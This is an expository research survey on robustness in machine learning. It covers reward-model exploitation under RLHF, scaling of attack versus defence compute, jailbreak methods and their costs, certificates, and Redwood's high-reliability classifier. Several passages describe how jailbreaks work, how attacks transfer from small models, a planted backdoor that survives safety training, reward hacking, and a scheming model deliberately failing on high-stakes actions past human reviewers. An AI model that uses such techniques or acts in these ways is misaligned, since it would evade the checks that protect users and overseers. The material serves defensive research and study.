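The search method matters as well as the divergence. Picking the best of 1,000 answers produces a divergence of about 5.9. Another optimizer allowed the same divergence could in principle produce the bad output 48% of the time. Best-of-1,000 selection can produce it at most about 0.1% of the time, because it can only pick a bad answer if one of the 1,000 is bad. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* recommends exploring milder forms of optimization like this one. Because the developer has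 to generate 1,000 answers for each one it uses, FAR.AI suggests training a model to imitate the selected answers.

In practice, developers often fix β and let the divergence vary, so a large enough error in the reward model's score can outweigh the penalty for divergence. With β = 1.38, the penalty is adequate for a bad output that starts at one in a million and scores five points above everything else, which ends up at about 0.1% of outputs. If the error were larger and the output scored ten points above everything else, it would end up at about half of outputs, making the same penalty useless.

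A strong penalty keeps the model close to the base model even if the base model is the source of the trouble. Gleave described a base model that already has bad aims. A little reinforcement learning won't remove them, and a lot of it would require a reward model that could withstand the extra optimization. The penalty also holds back new abilities that require the model to behave very differently from the base model. Work by Aouad and colleagues suggests that this trade-off is hard to escape, since the useful amount of divergence grew only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons. But they measured average quality, and the divergence that is best for the average answer may still be large enough to make a rare disaster common. Their experiments also selected among answers from a fixed model, so they didn't test whether collecting new judgements as the model changes would do better.

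### How many failures are tolerable

Neither method reduces failures to zero, so a developer also has to decide how many are acceptable. An AI system that takes 100 million actions a year and fails once in a million will fail about 100 times a year. If the developer can reverse every failure at an average cost of $10,000, the total is $1 million a year, which a large business could treat as routine. The same error rate is unacceptable if even one of those 100 failures is an irreversible catastrophe.

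Most real systems would fall in between. If one failure in a thousand is irreversible, the system has about a 10% chance of an irreversible failure each year and about a 63% chance over ten years. To cut the ten-year risk to 1%, the developer would have to reduce irreversible failures to one in 100 billion actions. Testing couldn't confirm such a low rate, because by the rule of three it would take 300 billion actions without an irreversible failure, or 3,000 years of operation.

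The developer could instead change what the system is allowed to do. Perhaps only 10,000 of its yearly actions need to be irreversible, such as deleting the last copy of a database. If the system fails on one in a million of those and a human reviewer catches 90% of the failures, the ten-year risk falls to 1%, even though the system is no more reliable than before. At five minutes per action, the reviews would take 833 hours a year.

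This calculation assumes that failures occur at random. A scheming model, or an outside attacker who could steer it, might make it fail deliberately on the 10,000 actions that matter. The reviewers would then have to stop deliberate attempts, and a 90% success rate might be far too low.

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI's lenient definition of solved robustness similarly distinguishes bounded losses from catastrophes. It allows small losses in trades, and even allows attackers to temporarily divert most of a system's resources, as long as the damage isn't permanent and the attackers eventually run out of such tricks. The last condition is important because small losses can add up. A system that lost 10% of its remaining resources in each of 20 trades would have only 12% left.

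FAR.AI singles out corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, as something that must not fail. Most of an AI system's decisions matter much less, so an overseer could be wrong about many of them and still be good enough if it reliably detected attempts to resist correction.

One commenter on LessWrong objected that the definition doesn't distinguish systems that nobody can exploit from systems that nobody will exploit. Read literally, the definition would count an AI that had seized control of the world as robust, because nobody would be left to exploit it. A threat model would resolve this ambiguity for outside attackers. For training, the developer would have to state how much optimization the overseer must withstand.

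### FAR.AI's forecast and its preference for fault tolerance

FAR.AI put the chance of solving robustness before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale, at 20%. It hoped for a sudden insight or for gradual progress, since more capable systems are often somewhat more robust. It thought a later solution more likely, at 45%, because much of the economy would by then depend on vulnerable systems, so research would get far more funding, and AI could do some of the work. FAR.AI compared this to cryptography, where codebreakers kept up with codemakers for decades until the codemakers pulled ahead. It gave the remaining 35% to robustness never being solved, because the same advances that help defenders tend to help attackers.

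These estimates imply an 80% chance that developers will have to use overseers that the first transformative systems could exploit to align those systems. A later solution would help with their successors, but only if the first systems turned out well enough. This is why FAR.AI cares so much about the choice between better overseers and methods that tolerate bad ones.

Gleave is no more confident in his later talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, where he says it is "far from obvious" whether the first models that can cause serious large-scale harm will still be vulnerable to relatively simple jailbreaks. Roughly 10,000 papers on adversarial examples have failed to solve the problem. But other problems went unsolved through more than a decade of research until more computing power and data solved them.

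In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI favors fault-tolerant alignment, which aims to produce an aligned system even if some of the helper systems have flaws. FAR.AI thought few people were working on this approach and that it might be tractable, while years of work on robustness had brought only modest progress. The paper compares robustness to fixing the bugs in a program, and fault tolerance to limiting what the program can do if someone exploits a bug. Fault tolerance still requires a trusted core, but that core can be much smaller than the whole system.

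One way to tolerate a helper's flaws is to isolate it. If it only inspects the finished model, the model should not be able to query it, and the developer should not use its results in training. This removes the trial and error that makes exploits easy to find. Isolation can't work for a reward model, because training depends on its scores.

Another method is to use several different kinds of checks, so that at least one is likely to catch a bad model. If three checks each miss 10% of bad models and their errors are independent, only one bad model in a thousand passes all three, but if the same trick fools all three, 100 in a thousand pass. FAR.AI warns that exploits often transfer between models, and that a system could combine several exploits in a single output. It therefore recommends checks that work in very different ways, such as searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and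 examining its internal workings.

### Evidence that would separate the two sides

Greenblatt and Gleave agree that training will exploit a fixed reward model if the optimization is strong enough. They disagree about how many human judgements it takes to keep up with the exploits, and about whether the exploits do lasting harm before people correct them.

Researchers could test the first disagreement by measuring how many judgements it takes to improve true quality by a given amount as models become more capable. Greenblatt's view implies that the number will fall, while Gleave's implies that it will rise steeply for tasks the base model can't already do. Popular chatbots are weak evidence because developers can choose to use RLHF where it works well. Gleave expected that for harder tasks, commercial pressure would push developers towards cheaper and less reliable scores.

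Gleave's rollback procedure could be used to test whether a temporary lapse in oversight does lasting harm. Researchers would let one model exploit its overseer for a while before people correct it, and would roll another back after each exploit so that it never builds on a rewarded one. They would then give both models new tasks with new overseers. If the corrected model cheated no more often than the other, Greenblatt would be right that a temporary lapse is mostly harmless. If it cheated more, or hid its cheating better, a developer would need an overseer that withstands each stretch of training, even if people were sure to correct the model afterwards. The attack on Hugging Face can't settle this, because its investigators did not examine how the agents' behaviour arose.

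The most important test for advanced AI would use problems whose answers the researchers know but the judges can't work out. As training continued, the researchers would compare the judges' approval with the share of the model's answers that were correct. If both kept rising, fresh feedback from judges with AI assistance might be enough even for work that people can't check alone. If approval rose while accuracy fell, collecting more of the same judgements would make the problem worse.

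## How attack and defence scale with compute and model size

The measured cost of a jailbreak applies to one model at one time. A developer planning its next model also needs to know how that cost changes as the model grows and as the developer spends more on defence and attackers spend more on attacks. Scaling experiments estimate these changes by running the same attacks and defences at many model sizes and budgets and fitting curves to the results.

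Howe and colleagues ran the most extensive experiments of this kind on language models, using two open-weight families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The ten Pythia models have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so they differ mainly in size. The Qwen2.5 models they tested are newer and have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

In six of the seven tasks, the models were classifiers choosing between two labels. The tasks were to recognise spam, judge whether a film review was positive, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords matched, and say which of two words was longer. Classification makes it easy to tell whether an attack has worked. It also allows a fair comparison across model sizes, because even the smallest model did well on most of these tasks before any attack.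 The seventh task tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests.

All three attacks added text to the end of an input. One tried text at random. A stronger one used the model's gradients to guide its search for text, which requires full access to the model. The third searched without that access.

### Model size on its own

Among models without safety training, larger ones were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the gradient-guided attack almost always succeeded against the smallest Pythia model, but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

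Larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently harder to attack when the task was to refuse harmful requests. But these versions had already been through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones had learned more from it.

Chance variation in training can affect a model's robustness more than its size does. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) took copies of Pythia models with up to about 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in the last 3% of pretraining, and trained each copy on the same task. The copies did about equally well on ordinary inputs but differed widely in robustness. These differences, or those from changing the random seed, could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. Comparing one small model with one large one therefore gives weak evidence about the effect of size.

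Research on image classifiers had already led to a similar conclusion. More pretraining data and deeper or wider networks made them more robust. Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), both cited by Howe and colleagues, worked out scaling laws for this improvement but concluded that scale alone was not a full solution.

Results for larger generative models are mixed. The preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists several studies. One found that chat models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Another found no relation between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. A third found that a jailbreak using very long prompts needed less material to succeed against larger models. These studies compared how easy models were to attack. Canale found no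 paper that directly measured how much defence a larger model needs to stay equally safe.

AISI compared frontier models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the success rate of attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The models also differed in their safety training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. But it gives developers little reason to expect a more capable model to be harder to attack unless they also improve its safeguards.

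### How success grows with attack compute

Attack compute had a much more regular effect than model size. If p is the attack success rate and x is the compute spent on attacking one input, the results of Howe and colleagues roughly follow

p/(1 − p) = c × x^a,

where c and a are constants that depend on the model, the task and the attack. The left side is the odds of success. With a = 1, doubling the compute doubles the odds.

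An attacker needs much more compute to reach a high success rate when the exponent a is smaller. Raising the success rate from 1% to 50% means raising the odds of success 99-fold, which takes 99 times the compute if a = 1 but about 9,800 times if a = 0.5.

Every query to a larger model uses more compute, and this alone could make the model look robust. To correct for this, Howe and colleagues divided attack compute by the compute used to pretrain the target model. On this measure, a was often smaller for larger models, though not for every task and attack.

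A lower a helps raise the cost of misuse, because it can leave an attacker without enough compute to reach a useful success rate. It provides no worst-case robustness, because on this curve the success rate keeps approaching 100% as compute grows, and the attack has some chance of working at any budget. The curve could bend outside the range that the researchers measured, but nothing in their data suggests a point at which more compute stops raising the success rate.

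### What adversarial training buys

Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably than increasing model size did. The attack success rate fell steeply in the first five rounds, to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. In one comparison on spam, an attack that used 0.0001% of the target's pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

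Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more compute, because each round costs more for a larger model. Canale measured this trade-off using the public data from the Pythia experiments, with an analysis plan registered in advance. The question was how much defence compute it takes to bring the success rate of a fixed attack on the spam task down to 10%. For models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the answer grew in proportion to

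N^0.60,

where N is the number of parameters. The 95% interval for the exponent was 0.42 to 0.78. According to this fit, a model 100 times larger needs about 16 times as much defence compute, although it needs only about a seventh as many training examples.

Since all the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, their pretraining compute grows in proportion to parameter count. Adversarial training therefore used a shrinking share of pretraining compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. If that trend continued, larger developers could carry out strong adversarial training more easily than small ones.

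The true exponent may be higher than 0.60. To spend similar compute at every size, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and increased the strength of the training attacks more slowly for the small ones. This probably made the small models seem to need more compute to defend than they do. Canale also estimated the exponent from only the four smallest models, which were all trained for the same number of rounds, but the 95% interval was then −0.37 to 0.87.

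Extrapolating from small models is also risky because a model can have several weaknesses, and the compute needed to fix each one can grow at a different rate. Suppose fixing one weakness takes 100 units of compute in a small model and grows with model size N as N^0.5, while fixing another takes 1 unit and grows as N^1.2. In a model 100 times larger, the total rises from 101 to about 1,250, which fits an exponent of about 0.55. Extending that trend to a model 10,000 times larger than the small one predicts a total of about 15,500. The true total is about 73,000, because the second weakness now accounts for most of it. Canale proves that for any sum of power laws like this one, a fit on small models underestimates the total at larger sizes.

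Adversarial training also works best against attacks like those the developer trained on. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, training against the gradient-guided attack protected models well against the weaker attack that worked without gradients. Training against random text protected them much less against the gradient-guided attack, lowering its success rate from above 95% to below 75% for small models and by even less for large ones. In Canale's reanalysis, no model trained this way reached the 10% target at any size or amount of compute the experiments covered.

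When the adversarial text came 90% of the way through the prompt instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, while some small ones stopped improving. But when the text came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected.

Canale demonstrated a similar problem by planting a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. If the developer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the behaviour, but otherwise it survived safety training in four of the five models. More compute helps little if the developer's search never finds the inputs that cause the failure.

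### The offence-defence slope

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues asked how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success against one input, and how this changes as the defender spends more on adversarial training. If D is defence compute and A is attack compute, a straight line on log-log axes corresponds to

A = k × D^s.

The exponent s is the offence-defence slope. If s is 1, an attacker has to double its compute every time the defender does to keep the same success rate. If s is below 1, a smaller proportional increase is enough. The table shows how much difference this makes over a hundredfold increase in compute.

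| Slope | Rise in attack cost when defence compute rises 100-fold | Attack cost relative to defence cost | Rise in defence compute needed to offset 100 times the attack compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10-fold | falls to a tenth | 10,000-fold |
| 0.7 | 25-fold | falls to a quarter | 720-fold |
| 1 | 100-fold | stays the same | 100-fold |
| 1.2 | 250-fold | rises 2.5-fold | 46-fold |

Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 for every model size. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

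A slope below 1 can still be enough for the cost-raising goal. Suppose the slope is 0.7 and a developer raises its spending on adversarial training from $10,000 to $1 million. The price of a 2% chance of success rises from, say, $1 to $25, so an attacker who spends that amount on each of many inputs now pays an average of $1,250 per success instead of $50. If a success is worth $500, the attacker used to make $450 on each one and now loses $750. The developer now spends 40,000 times the price of one attempt, up from 10,000 times, but the attacker still gives up because he only compares the cost of an attack with what he gains from it.

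The developer also pays for adversarial training only once, while these attackers pay again for every input. After 40,000 attempts at $25 each, they have together spent as much as the developer. The developer loses this advantage if someone finds a universal jailbreak, because attackers can spread its cost over many uses. Howe and colleagues tested attacks that started afresh on each input, so the slope they found doesn't measure how much adversarial training raises the price of a universal jailbreak.

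The same spending improves worst-case robustness much less. An attacker who tries 10,000 inputs at $25 each will still find about 200 that work. A slope above 1 wouldn't change this, because A is the amount an attacker must spend to reach a particular success rate. However large A becomes, an attacker who can pay it will still find inputs that work.

The slope matters most when the adversary is a training process, because the developer then pays for both attack and defence and usually wants the search to grow. Suppose a reward model followed the same law with a slope of 0.7, and each generation of training used ten times as much search as the last. The developer would need 27 times as much adversarial training for the reward model in each generation to keep the success rate constant. After three generations, search would have grown 1,000-fold and defence about 19,000-fold. Nobody has shown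 that reward hacking follows this law, and fresh human feedback might be a cheaper defence. But if it does, a slope that is acceptable for deterring fraudsters could make defence too expensive for alignment.

Howe and colleagues are more hopeful about the effect of model size. As models grew, k in the formula rose, so attacks needed more compute to overcome any given amount of defence compute. At a slope of 0.7, a hundredfold increase in defence compute cuts the ratio of attack compute to defence compute fourfold, but moving to a larger model with four times the k would make up for this. If k keeps rising with model size, attacking a large enough model might eventually take more compute than defending it. This comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model, which a developer may be willing to spend anyway for its capabilities.

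Gleave was less optimistic in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, an earlier talk about the same project. Doubling the compute for adversarial training had roughly doubled the compute an attacker needed, which implies a slope near 1. But defence still took orders of magnitude more compute than attack, so he called the balance "still very offense dominated". He thought developers should use adversarial training anyway, since they have far more compute than a nonprofit. He also pointed out that larger models are more valuable to exploit, which may cancel the benefit of making them harder to attack.

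### The cheapest attack sets the price

If a developer makes one attack require more compute, attackers can use another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a gradient-guided attack, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, and a set of ready-made templates. They tested these on open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests and up to ten attempts at each. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% success, in trillions of operations, and the share of requests that succeeded within ten attempts.

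| Qwen2.5 model | Gradient-guided: compute | Gradient-guided: success | Rewriting: compute | Rewriting: success | Templates: compute | Templates: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 99% | 15.5 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion parameters | 173.7 | 81% | 33.9 | 97% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 73% | 38.9 | 97% | 22.8 | 94% |

The cost of the gradient-guided attack rose 20-fold, but the cost of the templates, which were the cheapest attack at every model size, rose only 2.8-fold. An attacker free to choose would have faced only the smaller increase. This is a problem for Ehghaghi and colleagues' recommended goal of raising the cost floor, because the floor depends on the cheapest attack that works.

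Much of the 20-fold increase comes from the extra compute needed to run a larger model. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so an attack with the same number of steps would use up to 15 times as much compute. Greater resistance would account for the remaining factor of at least 1.3. The fall in the success rate from 99% to 73% also suggests that part of the increase came from greater resistance.

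The 2.8-fold figure for templates is hard to interpret for a different reason. Ehghaghi and colleagues include the compute used by a judge, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that classifies every answer as a successful or failed attack. Judging takes about the same compute whatever the size of the target. Since a template attempt uses very little other compute, the judge's share hides much of the increase from querying a larger model. If an attacker read the answers himself, his compute would have risen by a larger factor, but from a much lower starting point. The judge's compute doesn't affect the success rates, and templates still worked 94% of the time against a model about 15 times larger.

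Training affected the compute needed for the template attack more than model size did. For Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, the compute needed for 50% success rose from 9.2 to 52.4 trillion operations after the first stage of training, in which the model learned from example answers. Two later stages, which used preference data and reinforcement learning, lowered it to 25.7 trillion. The templates' success rate rose from 50% after the first stage to 90% after the last. A developer that tested the model's safeguards only after the first stage would have overestimated the protection of the finished model.

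Safety training can also make a model more vulnerable to attacks the training doesn't cover. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training on harmful requests in ordinary language. The extra training raised the compute needed for the template attack by 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations, but the success rate of the gradient-guided attack rose from 36% to 67%. With the extra training, getting help with some kinds of harm took about five times as much compute as with others, and cybercrime was among those that took the least.

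Attackers can also save compute by searching for attacks on a small model and reusing them on a larger one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed gradient-guided attacks on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and reused them on Qwen3-8B, 15% of the requests succeeded. Further searching on the small model did not raise this rate much. The method might therefore suit someone who needs a few answers more than someone who needs reliable help.

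### Buying robustness with longer reasoning

Developers can also use compute to defend a model when it answers a request. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before answering, and developers can let them do this for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* with two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They gave the models no adversarial training for the tasks and did not tailor the reasoning to any attack. In many cases, the share of attacks that succeeded fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

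Longer reasoning is a promising defence because the defender doesn't need to know the attack in advance, whereas adversarial training depends heavily on which attacks the developer trains on. But Zaremba and colleagues report "important exceptions", including settings where more reasoning did not make the models more reliable. A success rate that approaches zero on the attacks they tried also does not guarantee worst-case robustness. If longer reasoning cuts the success rate from 1% to 0.01%, an attacker whose attempts are independent needs an average of 10,000 attempts instead of 100. That could deter many fraudsters and give the developer more chances to notice them, but a long enough search would still succeed.

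The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on whether the attacker can see it. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning made smaller open-weight reasoning models more robust too. But when the attacker had access to the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Developers may therefore get the benefit only if they hide the model's reasoning from users.

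Longer reasoning seems to work best as an addition to adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that longer reasoning added the most robustness to models that were already robust, such as those trained on attacked data. Differences in model size did not explain the results. A developer whose model is not yet robust should therefore probably start with adversarial training.

Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every query, including legitimate ones. If it adds a tenth of a cent per query, a service with ten million queries a day pays an extra $10,000 daily. If 1,000 of those queries are hostile, that is $10 per hostile query. The developer could instead apply longer reasoning only to the 10% of traffic that a cheap classifier rates most suspicious. The bill for longer reasoning would fall to $1,000 a day, but an attacker who fooled the classifier would face the weaker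 defence.

### How far these experiments are from frontier systems

Frontier models are probably much larger than any model in the adversarial training experiments, which used Pythia models of up to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion. Llama 3, an open-weight family from 2024, already included a model with 405 billion. Training data may also matter. Size affected robustness less in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, and Howe and colleagues suspect that one reason was Qwen2.5's much larger training dataset, partly written by other models. A trend measured on Pythia might therefore differ in a modern model of the same size.

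Choosing between two labels is much simpler than writing an answer or operating a computer. An attacker gains something as soon as a spam label flips, while getting help with a complex crime takes a long series of correct answers. Classification resembles the work of the filters that screen conversations with hosted models, so the results may apply more directly to those filters than to the models behind them. However, the clearest scaling curves came from spam, and on the harmlessness task, which is closest to what a safety filter does, no model reached 75% accuracy even without an attack.

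The attackers in these experiments differ from real ones in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The gradient-guided attack needs access that users of a hosted model don't have, and no developer was watching or closing accounts. But the attacks on classifiers could only add a short piece of text to a fixed input, whereas a real attacker can rewrite the whole request or spread it over a long conversation. Neither Howe and colleagues nor Ehghaghi and colleagues used attacks tailored to a particular defence, though such attacks have defeated many published defences.

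The largest difference may be in the defence. Howe and colleagues measured the slope for adversarial training alone, using a fairly compute-intensive method of finding training examples. They think a more efficient method could shift the slope in the defender's favour. Frontier developers combine training with classifiers, monitoring and account bans, and the effort needed to break the best of these systems depends on all the layers together. An extra layer might multiply that effort while using little more of the defender's compute, or add almost nothing if the same jailbreak gets through every layer. Howe and colleagues suggest measuring combinations of defences in the same way, which would require running the attacks against each combination at several levels of compute.

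## What has been achieved towards worst-case guarantees

A guarantee would cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, unlike a measurement of how much effort an attack takes. Researchers have proved such guarantees for small changes to images and for a few narrow kinds of change to text, but not for a language model's behaviour in open conversation.

### What a guarantee requires

A guarantee needs a specification of failure, a set of allowed inputs, and a proof or exhaustive search showing that no input in the set causes a failure. This is easy for a simple machine. A lift with 12 floors, two door positions and three states of motion has 72 combinations, so an engineer can check each one for the failure of moving with the doors open.

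Nobody can test a language model on every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. A mathematical proof could cover them all without testing each one, but finding a network's exact worst case is usually NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, explain how researchers instead approach the worst case from both sides. An attack gives a lower bound on the greatest possible harm. A certificate, which is a proof about every allowed input, gives an upper bound:

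worst harm found by attack ≤ max H(x) ≤ harm allowed by the certificate.

Suppose the tolerable harm is $500. If the worst known attack does $300 of harm and the certificate rules out only harm above $2,000, nobody knows whether the system is robust. Settling the question would require either an attack that does more than $500 of harm or a certificate that rules out all harm above $500.

For language models, both bounds are poor. In early 2025, automated attacks were less effective than human jailbreakers and often failed even against undefended models, so Schwinn and colleagues concluded that these attacks made models look more robust than they were. Automated attacks have improved since then, as AISI's 2026 technique shows. Certificates face a harder problem, because a proof requires a definition of harm. People disagree about what is harmful, and some answers fall between a refusal and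 real help. There is also no simple way to measure how much two answers differ in meaning.

### Defining bad outputs and preventing them

A safeguard can fail because its definition of a bad output is wrong or because it doesn't enforce that definition. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) separated these causes by defining a bad output as one that contains the word "purple", so that the definition could not be wrong.

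The tests used three open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each, and questions likely to elicit the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make. The attacker had full access to the models. The table gives the share of answers that avoided the word, as a range across the models.

| Defence | Ordinary questions | Standard attack | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
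| None | 11–15% | not tested | not tested |
| Training on preferred answers | 91–100% | at most 3.5% | not tested |
| Adversarial training | 99–100% | 100% | 0–9% |
| Three ways of screening or changing the prompt | 100% | 0–100% | 0–38% |

Adversarial training seemed to enforce a ban on one word perfectly until Kim and colleagues ran the attack again on the newly trained model. If training can't reliably enforce a ban that simple, it is unlikely to enforce one on help with weapons, which is much harder to define. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness more widely when they ran adaptive attacks against twelve published defences.

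The experiment's results look better when judged by the goal of raising the cost of misuse. For one of the models, a successful attack took about 100 search steps before any defence, 500 after the first round of training and 2,300 after adversarial training. The number of steps therefore rose about 23-fold, and the amount of computation rose by more because the later steps processed longer text. If each step cost a cent, however, a successful attack would still cost only about $23.

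A much simpler defence solves the Purple Problem. A program reads each finished answer and withholds it if it contains the word "purple". This gives a worst-case guarantee, and the proof is trivial because every answer is checked before the user sees it. But the guarantee covers only the word itself. The model can still describe the colour or misspell its name, so keeping the idea of purple from users would require a better definition of what to withhold.

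Existing safety tests have a similar weakness. One test of toxic language used an automatic scorer to identify toxic answers. When Kim and colleagues used the same scorer as a filter, the measured toxicity of five models fell from 32–92% to zero, with no loss on a separate test of reading comprehension. The filter could not fail this test because both used the same definition of toxicity. Another scorer, built to recognize harmful answers, was a much worse filter. It rejected 64% of one model's answers on the reading test, although the questions were harmless.

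With output filters, the hard part is thus defining harmful text rather than blocking it. For weapons or fraud, developers have to learn the definition from examples, and an attacker can look for harmful answers that the filter misses. Filters also delay answers, because the system has to check text before the user sees it.

### Certificates for images and text

For images, researchers avoid most of the problem of definition by asking only whether a small change to a picture can alter its label. A common way to prove that it can't is randomized smoothing:

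1. The system makes many copies of the image and adds different random noise to each.
2. A classifier labels every copy, and the system returns the most common label.
3. If that label wins a large enough share of the copies, no small change to the original image can overturn the result.

The proof works because a small change to the image barely changes the range of noisy copies that the classifier is likely to see. In the standard version, if the winning label has a share p of the votes, the result is safe against any change smaller than

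R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 84% guarantees a radius of 0.5, and tripling the radius to 1.5 requires 99.87%. The defender could add stronger noise instead, but then the classifier makes more mistakes. Since the system estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

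DensePure, a leading method from 2022, uses an image-generating network to remove the noise from an image before classifying it. Its certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and whose labels provably stay the same under any change up to a given size. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, this was 77.8% for a tiny change and 54.6% for a change three times as large, which people still could not see. AlexNet, an early neural network, reached 62% on unaltered images in 2012.

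The guarantee also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. DensePure labelled 84% of them correctly, a level that ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier, while the best ordinary classifier scored 91%. The guarantee only covers changes within the radius, and a real attacker doesn't have to stay within it. Rotating the picture or placing a sticker over part of it can change the pixels far more.

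By 2025, certification still had not scaled well. Schwinn and colleagues reported that most methods either could not handle large datasets or added a lot of computation, and that a wide gap remained between what certificates could prove and what attacks could achieve. They expected language models to make both problems worse.

Certificates exist for text, but only for narrow sets of changes. Kumar and colleagues proposed one in 2023 for attacks that add a limited number of tokens to a harmful request. The system deletes tokens from the prompt in every way that could undo such an addition, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and refuses if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions must be the original request, so if the filter flags that request on its own, the system will also refuse it with any addition within the limit.

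The filter has to run only 21 times if the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, but 166,751 times if he can add up to three tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long. More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of 21 checks had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless prompt, the system would refuse 19% of harmless prompts. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request, or one whose original request the filter doesn't recognize as harmful.

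### Redwood's attempt at very high reliability

Even without a proof, a developer can try to make failures so rare that nobody finds one. The nonprofit Redwood Research tried this on a small task because it worried about future AI systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system designed to continue stories without injuring characters. A language model reads three sentences and proposes a fourth, and a classifier rejects the proposal if it seems to introduce an injury. A failure is an injury that the classifier lets through.

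Redwood trained the classifier on excerpts from fan fiction and then on three more sets of examples that had fooled it. Contractors wrote the first set by hand, and a language model paraphrased those examples to make the second. For the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

| Contractors' method | Average time to fool the original classifier | Average time to fool the final classifier |
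|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training therefore roughly doubled the cost of finding a failure. At $40 an hour, the cost with the tool rose from about $9 to $17. This is progress towards raising the cost of misuse, but it is far from showing that no failures exist. The tool reduced the cost by about as much as the training had raised it, since fooling the final classifier with the tool took only slightly longer than fooling the original one without it.

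The time contractors took to fool the classifier probably understates the protection of the complete system. Their attempts succeeded when the classifier's estimated chance of injury was below 5%, but the final filter rejected anything above about 0.2%, and a stricter filter should usually take longer to fool. On the other hand, contractors tended to submit borderline injuries, and researchers who used the tool themselves found more blatant ones.

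Ziegler and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary excerpts, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two. Adversarial training did not increase the number of misses here, but there is no evidence that it made random failures rarer. The measured miss rate was about 0.08%, but with so few misses the true rate could easily be 0.2%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in a million would require testing about 3 million excerpts with injuries without a single miss. Only 2.4% of the excerpts contained injuries, so people would have to label more than 120 million to find that many.

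Much of the system's reliability came from its strict threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts. This hardly reduced the quality of the stories, because a story can continue in many acceptable ways and the language model could always propose another sentence. The same strictness might make a general assistant much less useful, because some questions, such as what dose of a medicine to take, need one particular answer.

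### Robustness in the game of Go

The board game Go should be a favourable case for robustness. The rules define failure exactly, the legal moves limit what an attacker can do, and programs learn by playing against themselves, which is a form of adversarial training. Idealized self-play produces a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so neither training nor testing can cover them all.

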